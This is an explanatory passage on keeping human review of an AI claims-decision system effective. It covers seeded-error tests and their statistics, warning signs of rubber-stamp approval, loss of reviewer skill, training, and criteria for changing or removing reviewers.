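Seeded errors are the most direct way to find out whether reviewers are still checking. Suppose the claims office places 50 wrong decisions among the month's claims, and its reviewers catch 30 of them. Their catch rate is 60%, but with only 50 cases it is a rough estimate. A common formula for the 95% interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

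With p = 0.6, n = 50 and z = 1.96, this gives 46% to 72%.

Whether 60% is good enough depends on how many correct decisions the reviewers overturn. The break-even catch rate is about 16% if they overturn 1% of them, far below the interval, and 78% if they overturn 5%, above the top of the interval. A test that contains only errors doesn't measure how often reviewers overturn correct decisions, and a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100% on it. The office therefore also has to find out how many of the reviewers' overrides on real claims were right.

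Fifty cases are enough to detect a large drop in the catch rate but not a gradual decline. If the rate fell from 60% to 40% in the next test, that would probably be a real change, but a fall to 50% could easily be chance. The test also provides very little information about individuals. If ten handlers get five seeded errors each, one who catches three could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 23% to 88%.

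The result is only useful if the seeded errors resemble real ones. Yin and colleagues describe two ways to make them. The office can alter correct AI answers, which is easy to do in large numbers but may produce mistakes the AI would never make. Or it can reuse the AI's past mistakes, which are realistic but limited in number. If the office only reuses mistakes that reviewers caught the first time, the test will be too easy, so it should also include some that were found through appeals and audits.

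Seeding can also inflate the measured catch rate, because reviewers may catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common. If an AI is wrong on 1% of claims and the office seeds another 1%, reviewers meet errors twice as often as they would in a month without seeding. This is a good reason to seed permanently, because the measured rate then applies to reviewers' normal working conditions.

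The office should tell staff that it plants errors in some of the decisions they review, but not which ones, and make sure that none of these decisions reaches a customer. It is safest to plant the errors in copies of closed claims. At $6 a review, 50 of these reviews cost $300.

### Signs that review is failing

An office will usually notice other signs before it has a test result. The most obvious are that reviewers approve almost everything and spend less and less time on each review.

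A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of decisions if the AI were right on 99% of them, so near-total approval doesn't prove that review has failed. But the same approval rate would be alarming if the AI were right on only 94%, because the reviewer would be approving at least five of every six errors.

Review times can also shrink for harmless reasons. Reviewers may have learned where to look, the cases may have become easier, or the AI may have improved enough to justify less checking, as in Lijo's formula. Seeded errors can help distinguish these explanations from neglect. If reviewers take half as long and still catch 60% of the seeded errors, they have become more efficient.

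Some other signs are just as ambiguous:

| Sign | Harmless explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve decisions without opening the documents | The AI's summary contains everything they need | Whether they catch seeded errors that only the documents reveal |
| Reviewers disagree with the AI often when judging first, and almost never after seeing its answer | The AI's answer pointed out something they had missed | Who was right in the cases where they changed their minds |
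| Approvals speed up at the end of the day | Staff leave the simple claims until last | The catch rate at different times of day |
| One reviewer overrides far more than the rest | That person gets harder claims or knows more | How many of their overrides were right |

### Losing the skill to check

Even attentive reviewers can get worse if they no longer do the work themselves. Bainbridge warned of this in 1983, and the most discussed evidence that AI causes it comes from colonoscopy. According to Margondai and colleagues, a 2025 study by Budzyń and others compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors did without AI before and after their clinics began using it to help spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

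Critics have given good reasons to doubt that this shows a serious loss of skill. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas they were likely to have. The study covered only 19 doctors and didn't report how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The average number of adenomas found per procedure and the detection of advanced growths didn't fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become less skilled.

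Research on pilots is more established. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2014 study that found pilots used to automation could still fly by hand fairly well, but their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next had declined. If claims handling is similar, handlers who rely on AI will still know how to process a claim but may stop noticing when its details don't make sense.

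The evidence on whether other tools erode people's skills is mixed. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which habitual GPS users had worse spatial memory, but also reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Generative AI might do more harm than a calculator because it can take over the reasoning as well as the arithmetic, but the evidence for this is still weak. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong present a theoretical model in which AI assistance can lower productivity once the model includes its effect on how people develop skills.

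Handlers can forget skills they will never use again without harming anyone, but the claims office still needs people who can investigate unusual claims, audit the AI, decide appeals and take over if the manager stops the system. If nobody can decide ordinary claims any more, the manager can't stop the AI without leaving those claims undecided.

The usual recommendation is regular practice without AI. Margondai and colleagues and the World Economic Forum article both recommend this, mostly by analogy with pilots, who practice flying manually, but neither establishes how much practice is enough. The claims office can limit the extra work by combining practice with measurement. Handlers could decide 400 randomly chosen claims a month without seeing the AI's answers, which would take about 67 hours at ten minutes each. The office would also learn how accurate its staff still are and could update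 its comparison between them and the AI. Handlers should later find out which of their answers were right, since practice without feedback may make them more confident without making them more accurate.

New staff are a harder problem because they used to learn on simple claims, which are the first ones an office automates. They are also the most easily misled by a wrong answer, if the studies of radiologists are a guide. AI can make beginners more productive straight away, by roughly 30% for new customer-support agents in one study Margondai and colleagues cite, but that doesn't show how well they could work without it.

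The office can train reviewers on closed claims. A trainee decides each claim, then sees the AI's answer and then the true outcome. Some of the claims should be ones the AI got wrong, so that trainees learn what its mistakes look like. This could be better than the old way of learning, because a trainee who decides an open claim may wait months to find out whether they were right.

### When to change the arrangement

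An office should decide in advance what would make it reconsider who reviews what. Three events should always do so.

Switching to a more accurate model can make useful reviewers harmful. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly overturn 1% of its correct decisions. The claims office's present AI is right on 94% of 10,000 claims a month, so they correct 360 errors and add 94. If a new model is right on 99%, they correct 60 and add 99, so the office would make 39 fewer errors a month without them. A new model also makes different mistakes, so the office needs new seeded errors. For fact-checking, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a newer model would cut the share of statements worth sending to people by more than two thirds.

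The AI's old accuracy figures can become useless when a new type of policy appears, a district floods for the first time, or the number of claims the AI is uncertain about suddenly rises. The office should send the affected claims to specialists until it has tested the AI on them.

The office has to define failure before it runs a seeded test, or it will be tempted to explain away a bad result. If it wants reviewers to catch at least 30% of errors, it could investigate whenever they catch fewer than 15 of 50 seeded errors. It should look first at the workload, the screen and the files, because replacing a tired reviewer won't help if the new one also has 400 letters a day.

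Sometimes the right change is to remove the reviewer. The office can judge when this is so because it has the AI's original answer for every claim a reviewer changed. With the 99% accurate model, reviewers would override 159 answers a month, 60 of them rightly and 99 wrongly. A split that uneven is very unlikely to be due to chance.

An office with a very accurate AI might also want to remove reviewers because errors have become too rare to be worth looking for. Justifying this takes more evidence than a few weeks in which no one finds an error. In Lijo's example, where checking stops being worthwhile below an error rate of 0.85%, the office would need to audit about 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the AI's error rate was below that threshold.

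Before removing a reviewer, the office should make sure of the following:

1. Over several months, the reviewer's overrides have done more harm than good, or too little good for what they cost. Wrongful refusals should count for as much as the director has decided.
2. The reviewer had enough time, the full file and the authority to disagree. If not, the office has only learned that review doesn't work under bad conditions.
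3. No law requires a person at this point, and customers can still reach someone who can change the outcome.
4. Random audits and outcome monitoring already work, and enough staff can still decide claims if someone has to stop the AI.

The office can start with one type of claim, such as household contents, and agree beforehand on what audit result would lead it to bring the reviewer back.
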